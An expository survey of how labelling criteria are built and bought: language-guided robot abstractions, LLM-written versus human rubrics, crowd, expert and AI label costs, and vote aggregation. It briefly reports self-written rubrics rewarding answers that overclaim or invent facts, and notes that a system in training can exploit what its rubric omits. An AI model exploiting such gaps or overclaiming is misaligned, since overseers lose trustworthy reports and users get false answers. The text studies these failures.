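A language model can often identify from a request which objects matter. If someone asks a robot for something to drink water out of, a bowl is relevant and a wooden letter isn't. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues used this ability in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (2024) to simplify a robot arm's camera images before the arm learns from demonstrations. Software first turns the image into a written list of objects and their colours. OpenAI's GPT-4 then selects the entries relevant to the request, and an image editor blanks out everything else.

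If $s$ is the original picture and $\ell$ is the request, write $\hat f(s,\ell)$ for the simplified picture. The robot learns a rule $\pi$ for choosing actions that makes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \pi(\hat f(s,\ell)) - a \big\rVert^2$$

as small as possible, where $a$ is what the demonstrator did. The robot never receives the request itself. If it has learned to pick up a tomato and the user asks for "a fruit", the language model can work out that an apple also qualifies and leave it visible in the picture.

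The simulated world had 29 types of object and 81 colours and textures. For each request, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether the target object could match each of these, a total of 110 yes-or-no questions. For comparison, eighteen participants typed out the relevant objects and colours themselves and also corrected GPT-4's drafts for the same requests. Half started with the drafts. The methods that used GPT-4 took significantly less of people's time (p < 0.001), and the resulting robots performed about as well. With any of the three kinds of list, robots learned more from the same number of demonstrations than robots that learned from the full picture.

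Some of the time saved was on clerical work. "Bring me the heart" allows a heart of any colour, so a participant had to copy all 81 colours and textures into a file. Participants needed no expertise to know that the colour was irrelevant. The study is good evidence that a model can take over such tedious work, but weaker evidence about factors that only an expert would think of.

Users also care about things they don't mention. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who shows a robot how to throw away a can. The person steers the robot straight across a shirt on the floor but around a power drill. The request is the same both times and mentions neither object, so the original method would blank out both.

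The follow-up method looks for pairs of demonstrations in which the simplified pictures match but the robot's movements differ. It describes the two scenes to GPT-4 and asks for possible reasons for the difference, with a probability for each. If one reason is clearly the most likely, such as that the user wants to avoid electronics, GPT-4 uses it to choose the relevant objects again. If the probabilities are spread too evenly, the robot asks the user. The researchers measured the spread with entropy, which is highest when all the reasons are equally likely.

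On nine simulated tasks, robots trained this way tended to succeed more often than those trained with the original method, but the difference was statistically significant on only four. Each test used just five scenes, which may be why the results varied so much. In a study with 12 people, participants found that stating a preference in a sentence took less effort and was less frustrating than correcting a list of objects, but their ratings of the robot's performance didn't differ significantly. The researchers also tried the method on a real four-legged robot. After demonstrations with the drill and the shirt, it avoided a laptop it had never encountered in training.

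Both methods depend on software to find and describe the objects in a picture. In the real-robot trials, most failures happened because the software detected an object but described it badly. The language model can't select a factor missing from the list it receives. Both studies dealt mainly with types of object and their colours. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that properties such as relative position are harder to capture this way, and they didn't test them.

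### Criteria that chatbots write for themselves

For chatbots, developers often have a language model write its own rubric for each prompt and then grade answers against it, with no expert involved. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works on 1,147 pairs of answers from which people had already picked the better one. The pairs come from existing datasets, including HelpSteer3, and cover general chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following and safety.

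The researchers deliberately kept difficult pairs. In many of them, the worse answer is at least one and a half times as long as the better one, or has neater formatting or a more confident tone. In others, a correct conclusion hides faulty reasoning, or the prompt implies requirements that it doesn't state. For example, a request to explain blockchain to someone's grandparents implies that the answer should avoid jargon.

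Nine annotators with experience in the relevant fields wrote the human rubrics. For each prompt, two of them drafted criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer combined the drafts. Most rubrics had four to six yes-or-no criteria. Seven AI models then judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human rubric. The table shows how often the models chose the answer that people preferred, compared with 50% for guessing.

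| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Human minus own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

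The gap is about 27 points for most judges. Each judge is the same model in all three conditions, so the gap must come from the criteria. A judge can apply good criteria with 85% accuracy but evidently doesn't write good criteria itself. More computation didn't help: when GPT-4o-mini drew on 32 of its own rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria picked at random from the human rubrics.

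The criteria that models miss tend to concern whether the system should do what the prompt asks. One user asked for Java code to convert every possible database query from one format to another. The human rubric required the answer to admit that this is unrealistic and say which queries the code would handle. The model's rubric required particular programming tools, so it favoured an answer that falsely claimed to cover everything. Another user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but didn't give an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded an answer that asked for the rate, while the model's rubric rewarded correct arithmetic with a made-up rate.

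Safety prompts showed the largest differences. With one method of writing rubrics, Gemini-3-Flash chose the right answer on 25.3% of safety pairs using its own criteria and 91.3% using human criteria. Its accuracy with its own criteria was far below chance because a rubric that checks whether the answer does everything the user asked penalises a justified refusal.

Zhang and colleagues also counted how many of the human criteria the models came up with. Five methods of writing rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of them, and the method that recovered the most started from broad criteria written by people. Between 54% and 76% of the models' criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. The researchers call these hallucinations, which seems too harsh, since a criterion can be sensible even if the annotators didn't think of it.

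Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, found the same tendency towards generic criteria when a small open model wrote criteria for medical prompts from HealthBench. For a prompt from a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit, the model's criteria covered urgency and transfer to a hospital. They left out practical details in the physicians' list, such as arranging transport with the post's staff and what to do while waiting. After Dhole and Agichtein showed the model the physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions, the correlation between scores from the model's criteria and scores from the physicians' criteria rose from 0.43 to 0.55, although more of the model's criteria repeated each other. This approach applies the physicians' work to more questions, but physicians must still write the example rubrics.

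RubricBench probably exaggerates the gap for ordinary prompts because the researchers selected pairs that mislead judges. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B, without any rubric, agreed with people 87.0% of the time on average across three more general benchmarks. That leaves little room for human criteria to improve agreement. But when the model wrote its own rubrics, agreement fell to 78.5%, so self-written criteria can make a model a worse judge even on easier material.

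### Working backwards from people's preferences

Thousands of preference labels together can reveal the reasons behind them, even though a single label doesn't, because the reasons that matter recur. Several methods use this to recover factors from existing labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* has a language model propose principles that could explain a set of preferences, then keeps the principles that best reproduce those preferences. *What's In My Human Feedback?* looks for interpretable features of answers that predict which answer people chose.

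Sun and colleagues used the approach to try to close the gap on RubricBench. They argue that models write poor criteria because they describe what a good answer looks like in general, when they need to find what separates two similar answers. They therefore showed a language model pairs from HelpSteer3 with the human verdicts and asked which criterion would tell the preferred answer from the other. This produced a bank of about 1,000 criteria that can serve for any prompt. A small network learns which criteria to use for a given prompt $x$, and the system compares answers $r_a$ and $r_b$ by computing

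$$F(x, r_a, r_b) = \sum_{i} \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i(x, r_a, r_b).$$

Here $z_i$ is the judge's verdict on criterion $i$, positive if it favours $r_a$ and negative if it favours $r_b$. The weight $w_i$ is the criterion's general importance, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is its relevance to this prompt, which is zero for most criteria. A positive total means $r_a$ wins. The system learns both $w_i$ and $\alpha_i(x)$ from the human preferences.

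It then goes back to the pairs it got wrong or only narrowly right. For the prompts in these pairs, a language model writes more answers that look plausible but have a real flaw, and proposes new criteria to catch such flaws. After three rounds, the system uses the six most relevant criteria for each prompt. The method is named after support vector machines, classic classifiers in which the examples closest to the boundary between two classes determine its position.

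With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, these learned criteria scored 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 83.1% for the human rubrics and 59.0% for the judge's own rubrics. On safety, however, the learned criteria scored 83.8% and the human ones 92.5%. The learned and human criteria disagreed on 27% of the pairs, and each was right in about half of those cases. In one of them, a user wanted help polishing a personal statement. The learned criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions over the revised statement because none of them checked whether the answer had completed the task.

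The weights contributed a lot to this result. When the researchers kept the same six criteria for each prompt but weighted them equally, accuracy fell to 64.3%, only about five points above the judge's own rubrics. Besides producing better criteria, the method learned from people's verdicts how much each one should count, which makes it partly a way to learn a reward function.

It is also unclear how widely the result applies. HelpSteer3 provided both the training data and some of RubricBench's test pairs. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared text with the test, but the criteria may still reflect the standards of HelpSteer3's annotators. On the three general benchmarks, the method scored 87.2%, almost the same as the judge scored without a rubric. Criteria recovered from preferences can only describe what annotators rewarded. If annotators favored long answers, the bank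 could include a criterion that rewards length.

### Doing without human preferences

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, tried to improve rubrics without any preference labels. They start from the assumption that a stronger model usually gives better answers than a much weaker one. For each prompt, they collect five answers from GPT-5.1 and three from an old, small model. A criterion $c$ then gets the score

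$$e(c) = (\text{share of strong answers that pass}) - (\text{share of weak answers that pass}).$$

If 80% of the strong answers pass and 30% of the weak ones do, the score is 0.5. A criterion that every answer passes scores zero because it doesn't separate strong answers from weak ones, and a negative score suggests that the criterion rewards the wrong thing.

The system writes five draft rubrics and keeps the one with the highest average score. To find and fill gaps, it takes useful criteria from the other drafts, checks the rubric against each requirement in the prompt, and writes deliberately bad answers to see which faults the rubric misses. It also writes an answer that satisfies every criterion and has a separate reviewer model look for anything still missing. Finally, it deletes criteria that score below -0.10 and those that a weak or evasive answer could satisfy. The researchers ran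 these additions and deletions twice.

To test the rubrics, the researchers ranked answers from eight other models, some newer than GPT-5.1, once by the system's criteria and once by criteria that experts had written. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.428 across four benchmarks in medicine, finance, law and other fields, compared with 0.393 for the best competing method. Both figures are far below 1, which would mean identical rankings. For two of the benchmarks, the system also had material from experts, such as their step-by-step reasoning.

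On RubricBench, the system agreed with people on 59.8% of the pairs to which it gave clearly different scores. An AI agent free to write rubrics however it liked got 59.3%, a difference within the margin of error. The 59.8% isn't directly comparable with the 82.8% for the learned criteria, because Tkachenko and colleagues scored each answer separately and left out near-ties. But Sun and colleagues still got 79.7% when they scored answers separately.

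The difference between the two methods suggests that models mainly lack information about what people would prefer in difficult cases, rather than skill at wording criteria. The method that learned from 36,591 human-labelled pairs came close to the human rubrics, while the one that relied on comparisons between models stayed near 60%. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the data sources overlap and the two studies used different judges. Newer models may also write better criteria than the ones in these experiments.

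The generated rubrics can still be useful for training. A small model trained with them scored 20.5% higher on physicians' criteria for new medical questions than it had before training. Tkachenko and colleagues didn't also train a model on the physicians' criteria, so we don't know how much better those would have worked.

### Where people were still needed

The preference labels behind the learned criteria came from people, some of them specialists. These labels cost nothing extra for a team that can use an existing public dataset. A team in a new field would first have to pay for tens of thousands of judgments to avoid having an expert write a list of factors. Learning criteria from labels also reverses the usual order, in which the factors come first and determine what the labels measure.

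The robot methods needed much less from people, but users still had to state their goal and sometimes explain why they had steered around an object. No language model could work out a person's favourite food from two demonstrations, so in that experiment the robot had to ask.

Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review generated rubrics. They say this still saves an enormous amount of time, though they didn't measure how much. The researchers work for Handshake AI, which has a commercial interest in such reviews because it supplies AI developers with data from human experts. Their advice is still reasonable, because a system in training can learn to exploit whatever its rubric leaves out.

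Reviewers can spot a wrong item more easily than a missing one. In the first robot study, participants corrected drafts written by GPT-4. For "a vowel that has multiple colors", GPT-4 listed plain yellow, which anyone can see is wrong. For "a consonant that has any warm color on it", it left out the rainbow and magma textures, which a reviewer could only notice by going through all the options again. People make such omissions too. The researchers' own list of consonants for that request lacked the letter T, which GPT-4 had included.

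Careful labelling won't make up for an omission that nobody catches. Zhang and colleagues had two experienced annotators judge 100 pairs from RubricBench. The annotators chose the better answer 92% of the time with the human rubrics, but only 61% of the time with rubrics that Gemini had written.

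## Hiring people, or using AI models, to give the labels

After an expert has written the questions, a team can hire crowd workers, pay specialists or use an AI model to answer them, often thousands of times. In recent studies, labelling one example costs from a tenth of a cent to more than a dollar. Whether the cheap answers are good enough depends largely on how hard the question is.

### How a team buys a label

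Many researchers hire through Prolific, an online platform where people sign up for short paid studies. The researcher describes the task, sets the pay and filters the pool by traits such as language or country. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues used Prolific to collect labels for German restaurant reviews for *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026). They admitted only German speakers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland who had at least secondary education.

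Filters rely on what people say about themselves, which can be a poor guide to skill. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked people whether "they" in a Reddit comment referred to a group, to nobody in particular or to one specific person. Workers who listed skills in "English language" on Prolific got 68.5% right, and native speakers without that entry got 69.0%. The category may have been too vague to pick out people who had studied linguistics.

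A screening test measures skill directly. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had eight candidates label 50 German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants, and kept six of the candidates. The researchers also added those six people's answers to the set of comments on which they later evaluated their systems.

Even willing workers can misread the instructions. In the restaurant study, annotators had to mark opinions about food, service, ambience, price or the restaurant in general. Two students marked every topic that a sentence didn't mention as "neutral" instead of leaving it blank. Donhauser and colleagues added a warning to the crowd workers' screen.

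Teams mix in questions with known answers to catch people who aren't reading. Such questions are harder to find when the task is a matter of interpretation. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had people tag quotes from community meetings with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. They first gave 19 quotes to 15 people and made check questions from the tags that 13 or 14 of them agreed on. Each worker in the main study got two of these checks among 20 ordinary quotes. Workers failed 11.6% of the checks.

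Two checks would be too few for pairwise comparisons. Someone who clicks at random picks the right picture half the time, so they pass $k$ checks with probability $2^{-k}$. A quarter of random clickers would pass two checks, but fewer than one in a hundred would pass seven. However, the team pays for every check and gets no new label from it. If nearly everyone agrees on the answers to the checks, passing them shows only that a worker can handle easy questions.

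When work is bad, the team has to decide whether to discard the answers and whether to refuse payment. Hartmann discarded more than half of one group's work but paid everyone. Hakimi and colleagues paid the same rate regardless of how fast people worked or whether their answers were accepted. Refusing payment saves the team money, but the worker loses pay even if an unclear instruction caused the bad label.

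### What a usable label costs

The price of a label depends on more than the hourly wage. Suppose that $n$ people label each example, each answer takes $t$ hours at a wage of $w$, the platform adds a fee of $f$ as a share of wages, and the team keeps a share $r$ of the answers. Then

$$\text{cost per usable example} = \frac{n\,w\,t\,(1+f)}{r}.$$

In the hate-speech study, six workers earned £9 an hour for a combined 26 hours, and Prolific's fee added a third to their wages. The total was $416 for 5,000 comments, or 8.3 cents per comment. Some comments had three or six labellers, so the workers gave 8,150 answers. Each answer cost about 5 cents and took about 12 seconds. The restaurant study also paid £9 an hour, and having three workers label each sentence cost £0.41 per sentence, or roughly 55 cents.

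The number of usable examples can affect the cost per example as much as the total paid. Hartmann paid £15 an hour, a high rate for Prolific, and the 41 workers with supposed language skills cost $40.98 per 100 examples. Only 18 of them made it into the final selection, but all 41 had to be paid, so the cost rose to $93.33 per 100 usable examples.

Careless work explains only part of that rise. The selection first removed people who did worse than chance on comments that made sense only with the rest of the Reddit thread, which workers had to open separately. It then kept the more accurate half of the rest. This left 20 of the 48 people (41 workers and seven local students), so about 40 must have passed the first step and about eight failed it. If all eight were crowd workers, removing them alone would have raised the price to about $51. The rest of the increase came from keeping only the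 more accurate half.

Hartmann concludes that the students, at $68.75 per 100 examples, were cheaper than the crowd workers once spoilage is included. But only two of the seven students passed the same selection, so including spoilage for both groups raises the students' price to about $240. Discarding people also may not have been the best use of the money. The 20 selected people averaged 78.5% accuracy, while a majority vote among all 48 reached 86.2%, although the vote needed a dozen or more paid answers per comment.

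### The move to paid professionals

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains why AI companies now hire professionals as well as ordinary workers. Chatbots that had learned from ordinary workers' ratings became good at sounding clever but remained unreliable. Programming was an exception, because a computer can test whether code runs. Most professions have no such test, so AI companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write rubrics, which are detailed criteria for good work. Writing a rubric includes choosing the factors.

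Advertised pay for this work varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports a rate of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks the public listings of companies that recruit for AI training and gives each company's median hourly rate. The table shows the highest and lowest of these medians on December 4, 2026.

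| Field | Lowest-paying company | Highest-paying company |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 |
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |

Some of the spread reflects where the companies hire, but the spread is also wide among jobs open to people in the United States. For law, medicine and finance combined, those medians ranged from $24 to $300.

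An advertised rate also doesn't show how much work people get. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a startup that sells training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each a day, which a lawyer paid $400 an hour would earn in 20 minutes.

凤凰网 describes one of Mercor's contractors, a writer who goes by the name Katya and who lost her previous work to AI. After an AI system interviewed her, she had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She and several hundred others wrote questions that a chatbot's users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a long list of criteria that made the answer ideal. One task took hours, and managers referred to the company that would use the results only as "the client". She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a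 flat, but the project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor announced several days later that it was over.

The article appears to be a translation of a feature by Josh Dzieza in The Verge. Longreads' recommendation of the original says that Dzieza spoke to dozens of workers, and describes the work as low-paid, precarious and exploitative. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that Mercor ended a large project for Meta in 2025, and that contractors said it then offered them similar work at lower pay. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes pay of $150 an hour or more, but says that even the most qualified workers are expendable.

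Labels are cheap partly because workers bear costs that an employer normally would. They go without pay between projects and have little protection when rates fall. Some burdens aren't financial, and the people who labelled TikTok comments for about 5 cents an answer had to read xenophobic abuse. The students in the restaurant study received course credit, so their weeks of work hardly appear in the budget.

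### Crowd workers compared with experts

MultiPref is a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers, each judged by two crowd workers and two screened experts. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined the 2,885 pairs of answers on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. Even on these pairs, the two groups gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time, counting a tie as a verdict, and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

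Nothing in the data shows which group was right, so the 9.2% can't be read as the crowd's error rate. Over the whole dataset, the two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. Jha also examined MT-Bench, an older chatbot test whose authors judged the same answers as experts they had recruited. Those two groups chose opposite winners on 8.5% of the pairs where each was unanimous. Both groups had expertise, yet they differed about as often as the experts and crowd workers did in MultiPref. Some of the gap in MultiPref may therefore be the ordinary difference between any two groups of people.

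Despite these disagreements, the experts and crowd workers in MultiPref ranked the six chatbots in the same order. One reason is that a chatbot's score is an average over thousands of comparisons, so reversals in its favour largely cancel reversals against it. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed the chatbots' scores by between -2.1 and +2.8 percentage points.

The other reason is that most of the chatbots were far enough apart to absorb such changes. For two neighbours in the ranking to swap, the difference between their shifts has to exceed the gap $g$ between their scores. Jha estimates that this difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If it follows a bell curve, the chance of a swap is

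$$p = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{g}{2.6}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The largest gap was 11.1 points, which makes a swap practically impossible. The smallest was 0.8 points, which gives a 38% chance, so the unchanged ranking involved some luck.

Ranking more chatbots over the same range of scores leaves smaller gaps between them, so neighbours are more likely to swap places. If $K$ chatbots are evenly spaced and each pair of neighbours swaps independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one pair swaps is $1-(1-p)^{K-1}$. This chance is 28% for six chatbots, 86% for ten and 99.97% for twenty.

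These figures are rough. Jha trusts them partly because repeatedly resampling the real comparisons also changed the order 28% of the time. But the real chatbots weren't evenly spaced, and if one pair had a 38% chance of swapping, the chance of any change must have been at least 38%, not 28%. Still, a stable ranking of six chatbots doesn't show that it makes no difference who gives the labels. Who gives them matters more in training, where a system learns from individual labels, although Jha didn't test this.

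The restaurant study trained systems on labels from different groups and scored them against the labels two experts had agreed on for the test sentences. The task had an easy and a hard version. In the easy version, annotators chose a topic and a sentiment from fixed lists, such as "food, positive". In the hard version, they also marked the exact words that named the topic. The table shows how well a small Llama model did after training on each group's labels for 1,000 sentences. The score is F1, which is high only if the model finds most of the correct answers and adds few wrong ones.

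| Source of the labels | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| AI model | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| Expert | 86.4 | 71.5 |

The expert outperformed the crowd by less than one point on the easy version and by six points on the hard one. Agreement among the crowd workers fell from 79% to 32% on the hard version, as they marked phrases that were too long or split one phrase into several. The expert also had the advantage of having helped curate the original dataset. The expert's task was to review its existing labels, 1,333 of which needed no change.

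This result favours weak labels. If an expert can reduce a task to choices from a short list, crowd workers may do almost as well as the expert would. The hate-speech study also supports this. When Hakimi and colleagues asked workers for a single overall judgement of hostility, the workers barely agreed. Agreement became moderate when the researchers split that judgement into two yes-or-no questions: whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrays them negatively. An outside expert who labelled 120 of the comments matched the crowd's majority answer on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous.

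### People compared with AI models

AI models are usually much cheaper than crowd workers, though the difference depends on the model. The table gives the cost per labelled example in three of the studies. The last row comes from *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026).

| Task | Crowd workers | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Is this comment hostile to immigrants? | 8.3 cents | 0.1 cents |
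| What opinions does this review sentence express? | about 55 cents for three workers | 0.25 to 36 cents |
| Which chatbot answer or summary is better? | $1.30 (estimate) | 1.0 to 1.9 cents |

The cost of AI labels for reviews varies widely, from an open model run on the team's own computers to GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model. On the other two tasks, AI labels cost about a hundredth as much as human ones.

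Hakimi and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, because people and GPT-5.2 answered the same two questions about the same 3,800 comments. They trained small classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against people's majority answers on other comments. The human labels cost $316 and the AI labels cost $4.10. One classifier scored 72.6 when trained on the human labels and 76.0 when trained on the AI labels. Having GPT-5.2 label all 25,974 comments about immigration cost $28 and raised that classifier's score to 77.1. Two of the other three classifiers also scored higher with this larger AI-labelled set than with the human labels, but the third scored lower, at 71.8 compared with 74.0.

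A less visible drawback of the AI labels was overconfidence in the classifiers trained on them. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were more than 90% confident in 11 to 30% of their mistakes, compared with 2 to 14% for those trained on people's labels. A moderation team that reviews only uncertain cases would therefore miss more of the mistakes made by classifiers trained on the AI labels. GPT-5.2 also labelled far too many comments about border control as hostile.

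These costs exclude the work of designing the two questions, which was the same for both sources. When labels cost a tenth of a cent each, that work can easily become the largest expense. The two questions also improved GPT-5.2's labels. Classifiers trained on 3,800 labels scored 1.8 to 5 points higher when the model had answered the questions separately than when it had given one overall judgement.

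#### What a fixed budget buys

Banerjee and colleagues asked how a team should divide a fixed budget between human and synthetic preference data. They trained three small open models to give helpful answers and to summarise Reddit posts. The human examples came from existing datasets, including the general-purpose part of HelpSteer3. For each synthetic example, one AI model wrote a conversation or post and two candidate answers. Another model voted 32 times on which answer was better, and the majority decided. These votes made up nearly all of the cost of the synthetic data, though each vote on a pair of chatbot answers cost only about 0.03 cents.

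A third AI model then compared the trained models' answers with the preferred answers in a test set. The win rate is how often it chose the trained model's answer.

For helpfulness, $100 bought 76 human examples or about 9,800 synthetic ones. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off. For one model, Olmo-3-7B, the win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose from $400 to $1,000. The human examples, from HelpSteer3, barely improved the models at any budget up to $1,000. At $13,000, enough for 10,000 examples, they beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models.

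For summaries, human data never caught up. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-7B, which was already fairly good at summarising before training.

| Spent on human examples | Number of examples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 41% |
| $100 | 76 | 33% |
| $200 | 153 | 23% |
| $300 | 230 | 20% |
| $400 | 307 | 21% |
| $1,000 | 769 | 28% |
| $3,900 | 3,000 | 31% |
| $7,800 | 6,000 | 42% |
| $10,400 | 8,000 | 45% |
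| $13,000 | 10,000 | 52% |
| $15,600 | 12,000 | 53% |

A few hundred human examples made the model worse, and it took about 6,000 to restore its original performance. The researchers suggest that a small dataset disrupts a skill the model already has but isn't large enough to improve it. Synthetic data costing a few hundred dollars beat the 53% in the last row.

Mixing human and synthetic data didn't help either. When 95 to 99% of a $13,000 budget went to human data, a Llama model won 52 to 56% of its summary comparisons. It won 59% with human data alone and 72% with synthetic data alone.

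The $1.30 price is the weakest part of this comparison. It comes from a 2022 project that spent at least $60,000 on about 45,000 conversations in which crowd workers tried to provoke chatbots into harmful answers. Holding a whole conversation takes longer than choosing between two finished answers. Banerjee and colleagues repeated the calculation with prices from $1.00 to $1.60 and reached the same conclusions, but real prices could fall well outside that range. At the hate-speech study's price of 8.3 cents, 10,000 human examples would cost $830 instead of $13,000. The true price is probably higher than 8.3 cents, because chatbot answers take longer to judge than TikTok comments. Still, a team that only needs people to compare existing answers may find human labels far more competitive than this comparison suggests.

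The AI judge may also favour models that learned from another AI's choices. Two of the researchers checked its verdicts on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with the judge 72% and 76% of the time, and with each other 80% of the time. This is reassuring about the judge's general quality, but the sample is too small to rule out a bias towards synthetic data. The human and synthetic datasets also contained different conversations and answers, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference in results came from the labels.

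Labels from people are not always good either. One of the human datasets consisted of preferences inferred from the scores of Reddit comments, and all three models did worse after training on it than with no training. People upvote comments for being funny or early as well as for being helpful.

#### What AI labellers get wrong

AI models can be sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. Jha had three open models judge pairs from MultiPref, then swapped the order of the answers, and 24 to 45% of the verdicts reversed, depending on the model. When only the required output format changed, one model agreed with its own earlier verdicts 47% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues shuffled the answers across their 32 votes to reduce the effect of answer order.

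On pairs where their verdicts stayed the same after the swap, all three models agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. When Jha included every pair, the difference was smaller, and for two of the models it could have been due to chance. If the difference is real, an AI model is a closer substitute for crowd workers than for experts, at least for preference labels.

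On the pronoun task, the best AI model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, well above the crowd's majority vote of 86.2%. Only one person did better, a student who scored 95.7%. But some of the participants' mistakes were useful. The instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, and many participants ignored this because it seemed to conflict with the definition of the generic category. Their comments led Hartmann to revise the categories. The AI models tended to apply the instructions as written, so their labels didn't reveal the problem. A team that uses only AI labellers may save money but not find out when its expert has written a bad question.

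### Workers who use AI themselves

Some labels that teams buy from people may come from AI. Donhauser and colleagues prohibited outside help but acknowledge they can't rule out that crowd workers or students used language models anyway.

The best-known measurements of how often crowd workers use language models are from 2023 and cover writing rather than labelling. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West) estimated that 33 to 46% of workers used one when asked to summarise medical abstracts. A follow-up study put the rate at about 30% on a similar task. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to copy text cut that by about half. The rate for simple comparisons could be quite different. A chatbot saves a worker little effort in judging which door is open wider, but could save a lot in comparing two long answers about tax law.

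When workers secretly use AI models to produce labels, the team pays human rates for synthetic labels. Asking several workers also protects less against errors, because workers who consult the same model are likely to make the same mistakes.

Schroeder and colleagues openly showed some of their 410 annotators tags suggested by GPT-4 or Llama, and showed the others none. The suggestions didn't save time. On the main set of quotes, annotators took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, partly because those who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were. But these annotators adopted the suggestions often enough to change the overall distribution of tags, and they felt more confident in their answers.

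This is a particular problem when a team uses human labels to evaluate an AI model. In the experiment, models scored significantly higher when researchers graded them against labels from people who had seen the models' suggestions. The check questions didn't reveal this, because workers with suggestions failed them about as often as workers without. Such questions can detect inattentive workers, but someone who copies answers from a capable model will usually pass.

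## Combining several workers' answers into one label

A team that asks several workers about the same example needs a rule for combining answers that disagree.

### Majority vote

The simplest rule is to use the answer that most workers gave. Suppose each worker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, so one worker's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. With five workers, the majority is wrong when at most two of them are right. The chance of that is

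$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{5-k} = 0.00032+0.0064+0.0512 \approx 0.058.$$

A majority vote of five workers leaves 5.8% of labels wrong, which is the chance that at most two of them are right. The error rate is 20% for a single worker, 10.4% for three votes and 3.3% for seven. Going from one vote to three removes 9.6 errors per hundred labels, while going from five to seven costs the same but removes only 2.5.

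Voting helps only if workers are right more than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

### Estimating how reliable each worker is

A majority vote counts a careless worker as much as a careful one. To give careful workers more weight, a team has to know who they are, which seems to require the correct answers that it doesn't have. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for patient records, where several doctors had taken the same patient's history and nobody knew the true answers. Vaughan (2018), in *Making Better Use of the Crowd*, outlines their method as a loop:

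1. Guess the true label of each example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate how often each worker is right.
3. Work out the labels again, with more weight on the workers who have better records.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Suppose three workers judge which picture in each pair shows the door open wider. Worker C skips the last pair and the other two disagree on it, so the vote is tied.

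| Pair | Worker A | Worker B | Worker C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | left | left | left |
| 2 | left | right | left | left |
| 3 | right | right | right | right |
| 4 | right | left | no answer | tie |

If we count the tie as half a correct answer, A matches 3.5 of 4 guesses, B matches 2.5 of 4 and C matches 3 of 3. Four answers are too few to show that a worker is always right, so we add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each record. The estimated accuracies are then 4.5/6 = 75% for A, 3.5/6 = 58% for B and 4/5 = 80% for C.

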